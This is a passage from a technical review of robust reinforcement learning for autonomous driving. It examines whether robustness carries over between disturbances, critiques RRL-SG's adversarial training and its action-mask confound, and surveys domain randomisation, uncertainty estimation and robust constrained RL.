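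The last two rows are relevant to carry-over between disturbances. PPO and SAC were equally vulnerable to small errors in their inputs, but PPO crashed about twice as often under the chosen delays. A fourth policy, which used a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text), crashed in at most 2% of drives under random delays or small input errors, but in 62% under the chosen delays. It would have seemed robust if tested only against the first two. The experiment shows that resistance to one fault is a poor guide to resistance to another. Because all these policies had trained on clean observations, it does not test whether training against one fault helps with another.

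### How two tolerable errors can reverse a decision

A policy can pass each single-disturbance test and still fail the combined one, as a lane change shows. Suppose the ego vehicle is behind a truck and another car is following some way back in the left lane. From what it observes, the policy estimates a return of 16 for moving left and 13 for staying, so it moves left. However, the radar may place the following car 5 m farther back than it is, and that car's driver may be slower to make room than the simulated drivers were. Assume that each of these lowers the real value of moving left by 2. Moving left is still the better choice if only one occurs, since its value is 14, but not if both occur and their effects add, since its value is then 12.

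| What is wrong | Real value of moving left | Real value of staying | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16 | 13 | Move left |
| Radar | 14 | 13 | Move left |
| Other driver | 14 | 13 | Move left |
| Both | 12 | 13 | Stay |

The policy notices neither error and moves left in all four cases. Only in the last is this a mistake.

Yang and colleagues prove a general result about how much observation error a ranking can absorb. For each action $a$ other than the best one, let $g_a(s)$ be the margin by which the best action leads it in state $s$, and let $L_a$ be the fastest rate at which this margin can change as the observation changes. An error $\delta$ in the observation cannot alter the choice of action as long as

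$$\|\delta\| \le \min_{a} \frac{g_a(s)}{L_a}.$$

In the example the margin is 3. If it changes by at most 0.4 per metre of radar error, the ranking stays the same for errors up to $3/0.4 = 7.5$ m, so a 5 m error does not affect the decision. The slow driver reduces the margin from 3 to 1. The ranking is then safe only for errors up to 2.5 m, and the same 5 m error makes moving left the wrong choice. A tolerance calculated for one disturbance therefore holds only if the other disturbances do not reduce the margin.

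This could also explain why training on single disturbances falls short. A policy trained with either the faulty radar or slow drivers alone would learn to move left only when its apparent lead was more than 2, so it would accept a lead of 3. A policy would learn to wait for a lead of more than 4 only if it trained with both together.

Disturbances in reinforcement learning also compound from one step to the next, unlike in single-image classification, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. After the mistaken lane change, the ego vehicle is close in front of a car that is slow to make room. The policy must make its next decision from this situation, which training against either error alone may rarely have produced.

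### When training on one disturbance does help with another

Robustness has carried over in several cases. Liang and colleagues trained GRAD against an adversary that distorted the robots' actions, then tested it with up to 20% of the chosen actions replaced by random ones. Although its training included no such replacements, GRAD did better than the methods that Tessler and colleagues designed for action errors. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), an agent trained on adversarial observations withstood a blend of two attacks, one meant to increase its safety violations and the other to draw it towards risky rewards. Gu and colleagues found that PCRPO, an algorithm for tasks with safety limits, performed better with random disturbances during training than without any. Moderate noise may sometimes improve learning in general.

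In each of the first two cases, the new disturbance affected the same stage of the decision as the old one. According to Schott and colleagues, the stage matters a great deal. Training with altered actions helps a policy tolerate imprecise control but does not directly prepare it for a changed environment, whereas training with altered transition rules prepares it for a wider range of conditions.

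Robustness to one disturbance does not necessarily carry over to another, even when both affect the agent's observations. Yang and colleagues also trained CartPole agents on one of four observation faults (random noise, adversarial noise, blackouts and frozen readings) and tested them on the other three. Every agent solved the task under its own fault, but scores under unfamiliar faults ranged from 121 to 168. These tests included no agent trained without faults, so it is unclear how much the training helped. Changing how often a fault occurred mattered much less. An agent trained with 30% of its observations corrupted still scored 195.0 at 40% and 185.7 at 50%.

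A likely reason is that the same fault occurring more often needs the same response, while a different fault may need a different one. For example, averaging recent readings reduces random noise but doesn't help with a frozen sensor, because its readings are all the same outdated value.

Training can also miss dangerous disturbances of the very kind it was meant to cover. Liang and colleagues tested this by limiting how quickly an observation error may change:

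$$\left\|(s_t-\tilde{s}_t)-(s_{t+1}-\tilde{s}_{t+1})\right\| \le \bar\varepsilon$$

Here $s_t$ is the true state, $\tilde{s}_t$ is the reported one, and $\bar\varepsilon$ was usually a fifth of the largest error allowed at any one step. A radar that reads 5 m too long now would still read roughly 5 m too long at the next step. The usual limits already allow every such sequence of errors, so a policy robust to everything within those limits would withstand these errors too. Yet WocaR-PPO, a leading method trained for the worst case, tended to let the robot fall to one side when the errors kept pushing the same way. GRAD, which had trained on such sequences, scored 45% higher on average than the best rival. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) similarly concludes that earlier methods trained against known adversaries resist known attacks but remain vulnerable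 to new or more general ones.

In driving, caution is the response most likely to transfer, because a larger gap helps against almost any fault. In the truck example, a policy trained for a truck that brakes to a standstill starts braking early enough to also cope with a faulty radar or weak brakes, neither of which it trained for. When all three occur together, it brakes too late and hits the truck.

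## How can one policy be trained against two disturbances together, and how well does it do?

RRL-SG (He and colleagues, published online in late 2023 and in a journal issue in 2024) trains a lane-changing policy against false observations and changed dynamics in the same run. An adversary network generates disturbances, an actor-critic algorithm trains the policy to withstand them, and an action mask removes unsafe choices before the policy acts. The resulting policies had no collisions in simulated highway traffic, but the published experiments don't show how much of that came from the robust training and how much from the mask.

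### The adversary's two outputs

The adversary receives the same 15 numbers as the policy. Its first output, $\Delta_o$, is a list of errors to add to the observation. A squashing function keeps each error within a fixed limit. Its second output, $\Delta_d$, consists of five positive weights, one for each action, that add up to 1. He and colleagues describe the first as worst-case observation noise and the second as worst-case uncertainty about the dynamics.

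They score a false observation by how much it changes the policy's choices, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$J_o = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,M\big] + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s+\Delta_o)\,\|\,M\big]$$

Here $M$ is the average of the two sets of action probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,M] = \sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$ measures how far $P$ differs from $M$. $J_o$ is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the two sets have no action in common. Suppose that, behind the truck, the policy would move left with probability 0.7, keep going with 0.2 and brake with 0.1. If a false reading changes these to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, $J_o$ is about 0.25.

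This score doesn't account for consequences, so switching from keeping speed to accelerating on an empty road counts as much as switching from braking to accelerating behind a truck.

The dynamics term multiplies the five weights by the estimated returns of the five actions:

$$J_d = \sum_a \Delta_d(a)\, Q(s,a)$$

Suppose $Q$ is 15 for moving left, 13 for keeping on, 12 for braking, 11 for moving right and 4 for accelerating towards the truck. The weighted average is 11 with equal weights and 4 with all the weight on accelerating. Training the adversary lowers this average, so the weight moves to the action with the lowest value.

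A constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 combines the two terms into one objective, which the adversary minimises:

$$J_\Delta = -(1-\alpha)\,J_o + \alpha\,J_d$$

One network produces both disturbances, but they do not interact in this objective. $\Delta_o$ appears only in the first term and $\Delta_d$ only in the second, so the most damaging false reading is the same whatever the weights are. The RRL-SG objective therefore does not reward finding a pair of errors that are dangerous only in combination, such as the faulty radar and the slow driver in the lane-change example. In the pursuit game of Guo and colleagues, by contrast, the adversary built its second disturbance on the first.

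### One round of training

The policy and the adversary play a max-min game over a single quantity:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t + \beta J_\Delta\right]$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much the disturbances count relative to ordinary reward. Training then repeats four steps.

1. The policy drives in the simulator. It observes the true state, the mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero, and the car carries out an action drawn from what remains. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in memory.
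2. The actor learns from a batch of stored experience. Its update raises the probability of actions with high estimated returns and reduces the shift that the adversary's false observation would cause.
3. Two critics update their estimates of $Q$. The algorithm uses the lower of the two estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate, and computes its targets from slowly changing copies of both networks.
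4. After every few such updates, the adversary adjusts its own parameters to lower $J_\Delta$ on the same batch.

The policy therefore never drives on a false observation during training. False observations are used only in calculating $J_o$, to penalize the policy for changing its decision in response to them. The bound by Zhang and colleagues supports this kind of penalty. The penalty probably also avoids much of the instability that Ma and colleagues met when their adversary disturbed the car itself. But the policy gets no practice at recovering from situations that a wrong decision has created.

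### A worst action in place of changed physics

The actor's update follows this gradient, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy network:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q_{\min}(s,a) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\beta\,\nabla_\theta J_o\right]$$

The dynamics term is missing. $J_d$ depends on the adversary's weights and the critics' estimates, but not directly on the policy, so its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero. It can affect the policy only through the targets from which the critics learn:

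$$y = r + \gamma\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s')\,Q(s',a) + \beta J_\Delta(s')\right]$$

Suppose $\alpha\beta = 0.04$, leaving aside the observation term. One manoeuvre leads to a state worth 15.0 on average, where the worst action is worth 3. Another leads to a state worth 14.8 on average, where the worst action is worth 12. The dynamics term adds 0.12 to the first state's value and 0.48 to the second's, raising them to 15.12 and 15.28. The critics now give the second manoeuvre the higher value, because the worst action after it is less bad. This caution is sensible, though mild at this weight.

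The weights describe what would follow if the car carried out its worst action, while the simulator's physics stay the same throughout training. In the terminology used here, this is closer to action uncertainty than to dynamics uncertainty. The dynamics label has some basis, since a robust MDP can represent such execution errors, as Tessler and colleagues showed, and the weights can also stand in for weak brakes. But the weights cover only outcomes that the ego vehicle could bring about by choosing one of its own five actions, so they cannot represent the truck ahead braking to a standstill or the car alongside cutting in.

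The mask stops the car from trying the most dangerous actions, so the critics are never trained on the outcome of, say, accelerating when very close to the truck. But the adversary's weights still cover all five actions, so in tight situations, where robustness matters most, the "worst case" may rest on values that the critics have extrapolated from safer cases.

### What the convergence argument covers

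He and colleagues argue that training converges, treating the critics and the policy separately. For the critics, they include the disturbance term in an "augmented reward" and rely on standard reinforcement-learning results. Those results assume that the reward stays fixed while the estimates of $Q$ improve, but the augmented reward contains $Q$ through $J_d$.

With the extra term, the factor that limits the error in $Q$ after each sweep rises from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1+\alpha\beta)$. The repaired argument guarantees convergence only if this factor stays below 1. The weight of the dynamics disturbance relative to the ordinary value, $\alpha\beta$, must therefore stay below about 0.05 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and about 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

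For the policy, He and colleagues note that the game is zero-sum and cite results on such games, including a 1966 paper by Hoffman and Karp and a 2013 paper by Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick. These results cover games with finitely many states and actions, where each step can be solved exactly. RRL-SG has continuous observations and updates its networks in small steps based on samples, so neither side computes an exact best reply.

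Alternating best replies can also fail to settle in simple games. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Whenever one player switches to the best reply, the other can win by switching too, so the switching never ends.

The cited theorems therefore do not cover the networks that drove the car, although training produced working policies in all five runs. He and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation in their conclusion, where they leave theoretical guarantees of robustness and safety to future research.

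### Results in simulated traffic

The main tests used a simulated highway in SUMO, an open traffic simulator, with a speed limit of 35 m/s. He and colleagues trained each method five times from different random starting points, for 400 drives of up to 200 seconds. In training, a new vehicle entered the road with probability 0.12 each second. The tests used this traffic density, half of it, and double it. In half the tests, the trained adversary falsified what the policy observed.

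Three of the comparison methods, PPO, SAC and D3QN (which picks the action with the highest estimated value), had no robust training. The fourth, OARL, trains against false observations only. The table gives the average number of collisions. This is apparently per ten drives, since each evaluation averaged over ten drives and no figure exceeds 10.

| Method | Light traffic | Light, attacked | Normal traffic | Normal, attacked | Dense traffic | Dense, attacked |
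| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D3QN | 0.68 | 3.70 | 1.02 | 4.68 | 2.84 | 6.24 |
| PPO | 0.88 | 7.86 | 1.32 | 9.02 | 4.24 | 9.92 |
| SAC | 0.06 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 4.14 | 0.72 | 6.42 |
| OARL | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 2.18 | 1.58 |
| RRL-SG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this reading, PPO crashed in 99% of drives in dense traffic under attack, OARL in about 16% and RRL-SG in none. Five policies with 100 drives each give 500 drives per condition. That is enough to show a large difference between RRL-SG and the other two methods, but far too few to establish how rare a collision is.

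The returns are closer. Under attack, OARL earned slightly more than RRL-SG in light traffic (187.1 against 186.0) and in normal traffic (179.5 against 175.3). Both differences are small compared with the variation between evaluations. In dense traffic, RRL-SG earned clearly more (178.7 against 164.0).

Return is a poor guide to safety here. OARL crashed in 7% of drives in normal traffic but still matched RRL-SG's return because it drove faster, averaging 32.7 m/s compared with 29.9 m/s. The reward function allows this because a 200-step drive at 31 m/s earns about 178, and an occasional crash late in a drive reduces that only slightly.

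He and colleagues then tested the highway policies, without retraining them, at a motorway entrance in dense traffic, which is a more demanding change than a change in density. Without attacks, every method merged successfully in at least 96% of drives. Under attack, the success rates were 87% for D3QN, 91% for PPO, 94% for SAC, 99% for OARL and 100% for RRL-SG. The difference between OARL and RRL-SG is one drive out of 100.

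The methods differed more in speed. RRL-SG averaged 24 m/s with or without attacks, while OARL averaged 17 m/s. Merging faster without collisions is an advantage because hesitating at an entrance also endangers the traffic behind.

### Which part prevented the collisions?

False observations explain little of the difference between OARL and RRL-SG. In dense traffic, OARL crashed in about 22% of drives without an attack and 16% with one, so the attack did not cause its crashes. OARL probably crashed because it had trained in normal traffic and drove too fast for dense traffic. RRL-SG also trained in normal traffic, but its mask blocks acceleration when the gap ahead is too short and blocks lane changes into small gaps.

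None of the competing methods had a mask. He and colleagues credit the mask with the low number of collisions during training, and it could also explain the zero collision counts in testing. Separating its effect from that of training against two disturbances would require an ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time. They could test SAC with the same mask, RRL-SG without the mask, and RRL-SG with the mask but without the dynamics term. He and colleagues report no such tests, so their results show that the full method works in these conditions, but not how much training against two disturbances contributes.

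The mask takes the state as its input, but the paper does not make clear whether that state contained the true or the falsified distances in the tests under attack. If it contained the true ones, the mask could prevent collisions however badly the attack misled the policy.

The attacks came from "the trained adversary", and the paper reports no test against a new adversary trained on the finished policy. That test is tougher because a policy may learn to resist only one particular opponent. Ma and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both used it.

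There is even less evidence on dynamics. The test attacks altered only observations, so they did not use the adversary's second output, the five weights. The surrounding cars all followed the simulator's standard driver model. The tests varied traffic density and road layout but did not include slippery roads, worn brakes or drivers who behave differently from those in training.

He and colleagues judged robustness to changing dynamics by what they call the mean square deviation of returns, which was 7.5 for RRL-SG, 12.7 for OARL, 16.1 for PPO, 31.2 for D3QN and 39.6 for SAC. Each number equals the average of the spreads the paper lists for the six conditions. The measure covers only how much returns vary within a condition, so it misses any fall from one condition to the next and would give an almost perfect score to a policy that crashed immediately on every drive.

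In the merging test, PPO's score of 7.2 was close to OARL's 6.6, even though an attack reduced PPO's average return from 122.8 to 75.4 and barely changed OARL's.

A more informative comparison is the change in average return between normal and dense traffic without attacks:

| Method | Return in normal traffic | Return in dense traffic | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D3QN | 148.7 | 100.8 | −32% |
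| PPO | 169.7 | 122.2 | −28% |
| SAC | 164.9 | 143.6 | −13% |
| OARL | 178.4 | 158.2 | −11% |
| RRL-SG | 181.9 | 180.1 | −1% |

RRL-SG looks even better by this measure than by the statistic in its paper. It lost almost no performance in denser traffic, though the mask may again be the reason.

### Steady or unresponsive?

In the paper's tests, the attacks barely shifted RRL-SG's choices. The average shift in dense traffic, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41 for SAC, 0.25 for PPO, 0.0013 for OARL and about 0.000000000002 for RRL-SG. A shift this small suggests that RRL-SG gives nearly all its probability to one action, and a test with a real vehicle supports this.

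He and colleagues tested the trained policies on Hunter, a small, slow robot vehicle, in an empty 8 m by 8 m space. Each run lasted five seconds, with 30 decisions a second, and the attack began halfway through. Without the attack, every policy drove straight. Under attack, all five D3QN policies and all five SAC policies turned, as did four of the five PPO policies and one of the five OARL policies. None of the five RRL-SG policies turned, but a difference of one policy in five is no evidence that RRL-SG resists the attack better than OARL.

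The car had nothing to avoid in this test, so driving straight was always correct, and a policy that always accelerates would have passed just as well. In the run for which the paper gives action probabilities, RRL-SG assigned about 100% to "accelerate" both before and during the attack.

The remaining probabilities show that the attack did affect the network. The probability of turning right rose by a factor of 170,000, from about $4 \times 10^{-15}$ to $7 \times 10^{-10}$. Such changes are hard to see because the network's raw scores are turned into probabilities by a softmax function, which exponentiates them. When one score is far ahead, its probability stays close to 1 even if the others rise considerably. The attack cut the lead of "accelerate" over "turn right" in raw score by over a third, from about 33 to 21, but did not come close to changing the decision.

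He and colleagues measured the policy's shifts before the mask acts, so the choice that remains after masking may be much less steady than the reported number implies. If a car ahead were too close and the mask blocked acceleration, the other four actions would share the whole probability in proportion to their tiny original values. With the published figures, the chance of turning left or right would then be 16% without the attack and 27% with it.

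The mask could even encourage such one-sided preferences. It prevents the collisions from which the policy would otherwise learn not to accelerate near other cars, so the policy may rely on the mask instead of learning this. The highway results cannot confirm or rule this out. RRL-SG drove slightly slower in denser traffic, but either the policy or the mask could have caused this.

Experiments with other methods confirm that a policy can choose steady actions and still not be robust. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, small changes to the observations hardly altered the actions of TD3, another standard algorithm. Yet when an adversary planned its false readings over many steps, TD3 completed an unprotected left turn in only 3% to 5% of drives at the two larger attack strengths. In one sample drive, several other policies also shifted only a little at each step, but the shifts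 accumulated until the car hit crossing traffic. A score such as $J_o$, which measures each step separately, would not capture this accumulation.

### Stronger adversaries and a successor

He, Huang and Lv (2024) presented DARRL, a close relative of RRL-SG that trains against false observations alone, in *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*. Independent researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University tested DARRL twice on the same simulated left turn, each time comparing it with a new method of their own. The first was IGCARL, from *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, and the second was CARRL, from *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the percentage of drives that ended in a collision, by the largest error the adversary could add to each observed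 value.

| Largest error | DARRL, first re-run | IGCARL | DARRL, second re-run | CARRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.5 | 0 | 18.3 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 4.0 | not tested | not tested |
| 0.03 | 42.8 | 25.5 | 51.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.05 | 31.8 | 12.8 | 57.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.07 | not tested | not tested | 65.2 | 38.7 |

DARRL withstood the smallest errors but failed badly against larger ones. The exact rates are not very reliable, because with no attack, the same method on the same task crashed in 1.5% of drives in one paper and 18.3% in the other. Details of training evidently matter a great deal. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own.

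Both papers used stronger adversaries than the ones He and colleagues trained against. The stronger adversaries received a reward only when the car crashed, and learned to plan ahead. Wei and colleagues limited their adversary to five false observations per drive of up to 30 steps, and it still made DARRL crash in over half the drives.

The group objects to zero-sum training because the policy's reward includes speed and comfort as well as safety, so an adversary that only lowers this reward may mainly slow the car down. This objection is fairly weak for RRL-SG's dynamics term, because a crash also forfeits all later reward. It is stronger for the observation term, which rewards any change of action, dangerous or not.

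Without attacks, CARRL drove more slowly than PPO, averaging 11.0 m/s compared with 13.0, though both completed every turn. In an ablation, Wei and colleagues trained a version of CARRL against false observations at every step. When they attacked both versions at every step, the original had a 26.8% lower collision rate than the version trained for that attack, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. They suggest that a policy needs enough undisturbed driving in its training to learn how to drive normally. If so, training against two disturbances at every step could do harm, and RRL-SG's choice to keep its driving experience undisturbed looks sound.

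*Toward Trustworthy Policy Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents ARRL, the direct successor to RRL-SG, designed for continuous control instead of five fixed actions. As in RRL-SG, one adversary learns disturbances to observations and dynamics together. ARRL maximises return while keeping the effect of both disturbances on the policy below a set limit. The paper's abstract describes no action mask, so the results roughly indicate what such training achieves without one. The table gives collision rates in percent, with attacks on observations only. NARRL is another robust method.

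| Method | Junction | Junction, attacked | Motorway entrance | Motorway entrance, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 20 | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| SAC | 5 | 55 | 28 | 24 |
| NARRL | 17 | 35 | 16 | 14 |
| ARRL | 2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |

At the junction, ARRL crashed far less often under attack than any other policy, and it kept its speed of 13.2 m/s, while SAC slowed from 12.2 to 8.0 m/s. At the motorway entrance, the attacks did not clearly change any policy's collision rate, and ARRL's advantage over NARRL was well within the variation between runs. ARRL and RRL-SG use different algorithms and were tested on different tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the mask. Still, ARRL was trained on much the same idea and crashed in roughly one drive in eight under attack, which makes it harder to attribute RRL-SG's zero collision rates to robust training alone.

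## What other ways are there to prepare a policy for several unknowns?

RRL-SG trains a policy against an adversary. Domain randomisation is a cruder method that needs no adversary and instead trains the policy in simulations whose conditions vary at random. It handles several sources of uncertainty as easily as one, because the simulator can sample a sensor error, a slow-responding car and a careless driver for the same drive.

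### Varying everything at once

The largest attempt in driving is Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train one neural network that controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. Researchers call this self-play because the policy learns among copies of itself. The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated km in under ten days and trained without any recordings of human drivers.

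The simulator adds noise to each vehicle's observations of itself and shows the vehicle only the 20 nearest road users and about half of the map points. Vehicles respond to throttle and steering with 0.8 to 1.25 times the normal strength. Each driver has its own reward weights for collisions, red lights and comfort, so some drive cautiously and a few drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

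Training maximises the average return over all these worlds. If $\xi$ stands for one random draw of sensors, vehicle and drivers, and $p$ for how often each draw occurs, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[G_0 \mid \pi, \xi]\,\big].$$

A policy can be trained to maximize its average return over possible worlds or, as in a robust MDP, its worst-case return. Suppose the road is icy in 1% of training drives. Following a truck at a short gap returns 17 on a dry road and 5 on ice, while a long gap returns 16 and 14. The short gap has the better average, 16.88 against 15.98, so a policy trained on the average learns to follow closely even though it has met ice many times. The long gap has the better average only if more than 10% of drives are icy. Worst-case training leads to the long gap however rare ice is, because the lowest return is 14 with the long gap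 and 5 with the short one.

The policy did well in simulators it had not trained in. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios based on Waymo's recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that the policy caused and could have avoided only five of them. They attribute most of the others to simulated drivers that swerved into the ego vehicle or to scenarios that began with a collision already under way.

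The best-known Gigaflow result, over 3 million km between incidents, comes from the Gigaflow simulator itself, under easier conditions than in training. For this test, the researchers reduced the noise in the dynamics, let the policy decide more often and gave every driver reward weights that put safety first. The same network drove all the traffic. The distance corresponds to 17.5 years of driving at an average of about 20 km/h. The paper cites, for reference, an average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, but those drivers share the road with strangers, often at several times that speed.

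Gigaflow also randomises the vehicle's throttle and steering response, but its policy receives these values as input. The policy therefore learns to drive many known cars, and somebody would have to measure the values on a real car. Maximum braking is 5 m/s² for every vehicle, so no car in training has permanently weak brakes.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and hid the vehicle's physics from the policy. Steering and acceleration responded with 0.9 to 1.1 times the commanded strength. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the controls behave differently from those in training. The range is too narrow to include the worn brakes of the truck example, which deliver 80% of the commanded braking. They also varied tyre grip, but even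 the lowest value allowed 6.9 m/s² of braking, and the policy never commanded more than 4 m/s². Grip therefore mattered only when the car was turning, and ice did not occur. They assumed perfect observation, which they call a fundamental limitation.

Their two policies had driving scores of about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Much of the gap comes from the policies breaking traffic rules and missing turns. The policy that did better in traffic collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow on these routes, but about five times as often in the Waymo scenarios (2.20% compared with 0.43%).

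In one experiment, the researchers placed two copies of the policy on a collision course at 63 junctions, one on the main road and one behind a stop line. The copies never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the behaviour in only one case, so the copies had evidently learned a convention of their own. It works among copies, but a human on the main road expects the other car to wait. Random reward weights change how reckless a driver is, but they do not add conventions that no copy has learned. *SPACeR* (2025) also names divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play policies on roads, and adds a reward for driving like a model of human traffic.

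Later systems cover a wider range of conditions. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) adds construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, and gives trucks their own tyre physics. Its policy ranked first on two planning benchmarks, one of them devoted to rare interactive situations. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate dynamics and rewards, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from images. The amount of training data may matter less than Gigaflow's results suggest. *CaRL* (2025) used the same learning algorithm with a thousandth of the data and scored 93.1 on a benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93.8.

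### Estimating uncertainty while driving

A randomised policy has no separate signal that a situation is new. Hoel and colleagues' ensemble quantile networks, the 2021 method tested at the hidden junction, provide one by combining two estimates.

The estimate of chance comes from learning the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. For each action $a$ and each fraction $\tau$ between 0 and 1, a quantile network predicts the return $Z_\tau(s,a)$ that the drive will fall short of with probability $\tau$. For $\tau = 0.1$, training penalises a prediction that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the prediction settles where one return in ten lies below it. The estimate of missing knowledge comes from disagreement among several such networks. The uncertainty counts as chance if every network predicts that accelerating could return either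 2 or 12, and as missing knowledge if half the networks predict 2 and the others 12.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* applies this to policies that cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, using a camera and a laser scanner. Let $C_h(s,a)$ be network $h$'s average over the worst part of its predicted returns. The two measures are

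$$U_{\text{knowledge}}(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a} \mathrm{Var}_h\big[C_h(s,a)\big], \qquad U_{\text{chance}}(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}_\tau\big[\bar{Z}_\tau(s,a)\big],$$

where $\bar{Z}_\tau$ is the average prediction of all networks and $\tau$ runs over the low fractions only. During training, a rule-based driver takes over for several steps whenever either measure is high compared with its recent values. The policy must then drive alone for a while before it may ask for help again. This raised the success rate from 67% to 74% in fairly dense traffic and from 55% to 61% in the densest, though individual results varied by around five points.

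No expert is available in use, so the car brakes to a stop whenever $U_{\text{chance}}$ exceeds the level that 90% of validation cases stayed below. Success rose again, to 76%, but the gain is small enough to be noise. About one drive in four still failed, counting timeouts as well as crashes. The rule does not use $U_{\text{knowledge}}$, so a situation unlike anything in training does not by itself make the car stop.

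*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the estimate to change how the policy plans. An ensemble of networks predicts the surrounding traffic and the probability of a violation. When the predictions are uncertain, the method predicts fewer steps ahead, because errors build up with each step. It also treats other vehicles as closer than predicted, which widens the safety margin. Over seven settings in SUMO, its policy collided in 4% of drives on average, compared with 12% for plain SAC.

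A simple car-following rule did almost as well in one comparison. At two successive junctions with traffic lights, in heavy traffic, the rule and the new method both collided in 3% of drives, though the rule drove more slowly. The method's limit on risk is also loose. It combines the predicted violation probability $\hat{c}$ and the uncertainty $\hat\sigma$, each scaled from 0 to 1, and requires $0.9\,\hat{c} + 0.1\,\hat\sigma$ to stay below 0.5 on average. Even at maximum uncertainty, this permits an average $\hat{c}$ of 0.44. If the predicted risk of an action is too high during testing, the method adds random noise to the action, which may not make it safer.

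All these estimates depend on the networks' inputs. If the true gap to the truck is 27 m but the radar reports 32 m, every network in the ensemble receives 32 m. Such a gap is ordinary and appeared thousands of times in training, so the networks agree and are all wrong. Disagreement can reveal a strange observation, but not a false one that is plausible. Worn brakes can also stay hidden until the car has braked for some time. Young's proof showed that disagreement can vanish while real uncertainty remains. Networks that share most of their layers, as in the expert-advice method, may be especially prone to making the same mistake.

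The learned spread of returns has a different weakness, because it reflects how often events happened in training. If one driver in a thousand cut in during training but one in fifty does on a real road, the network will underestimate the risk, and its output will give no indication that the estimate is unreliable.

The response to high uncertainty can also cause harm. Stopping is sensible before a hidden junction, but on a motorway it creates a stationary obstacle for the traffic behind.

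### Limiting expected harm in the worst case

Constrained reinforcement learning separates harm from reward. It gives each unsafe event a cost $c$ and maximises the return subject to a limit $\eta$ on the expected total cost. In the robust version, the limit must hold under the worst permitted disturbance $\nu$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, \pi, \nu\Big] \le \eta.$$

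Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, apply this to false observations. A network learns the worst-case cost $\bar{Q}_c$ from the equation

$$\bar{Q}_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} \bar{Q}_c(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\Omega(s')$ contains every action that some permitted false reading could make the policy choose. If the true gap is 27 m and readings from 22 to 32 m are possible, the policy might brake or might keep going, and the equation counts whichever costs more. No adversary has to be trained. (The paper's training formula has a minimum where its definition has this maximum, presumably a misprint.) The method also limits how strongly rewards are correlated over time and how abruptly their spread changes, which is meant to make them harder for an attacker to predict.

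The tests used a simulated ball and a simulated car, which had to circle inside a safe zone or run between two boundaries. One attack was designed both to lower the reward and to raise the cost, and it let the observation error drift and grow. Another, the "max-cost" attack, was designed only to raise the cost and had no limit on how fast the error could change. The table shows average costs, and the competing method in it was trained against the max-cost attack.

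| Task | TCRL, drifting error | Rival, drifting error | TCRL, max-cost attack | Rival, max-cost attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, circle | 3.84 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 8.58 |
| Ball, run | 1.56 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 4.58 |
| Car, circle | 2.38 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.74 |
| Car, run | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

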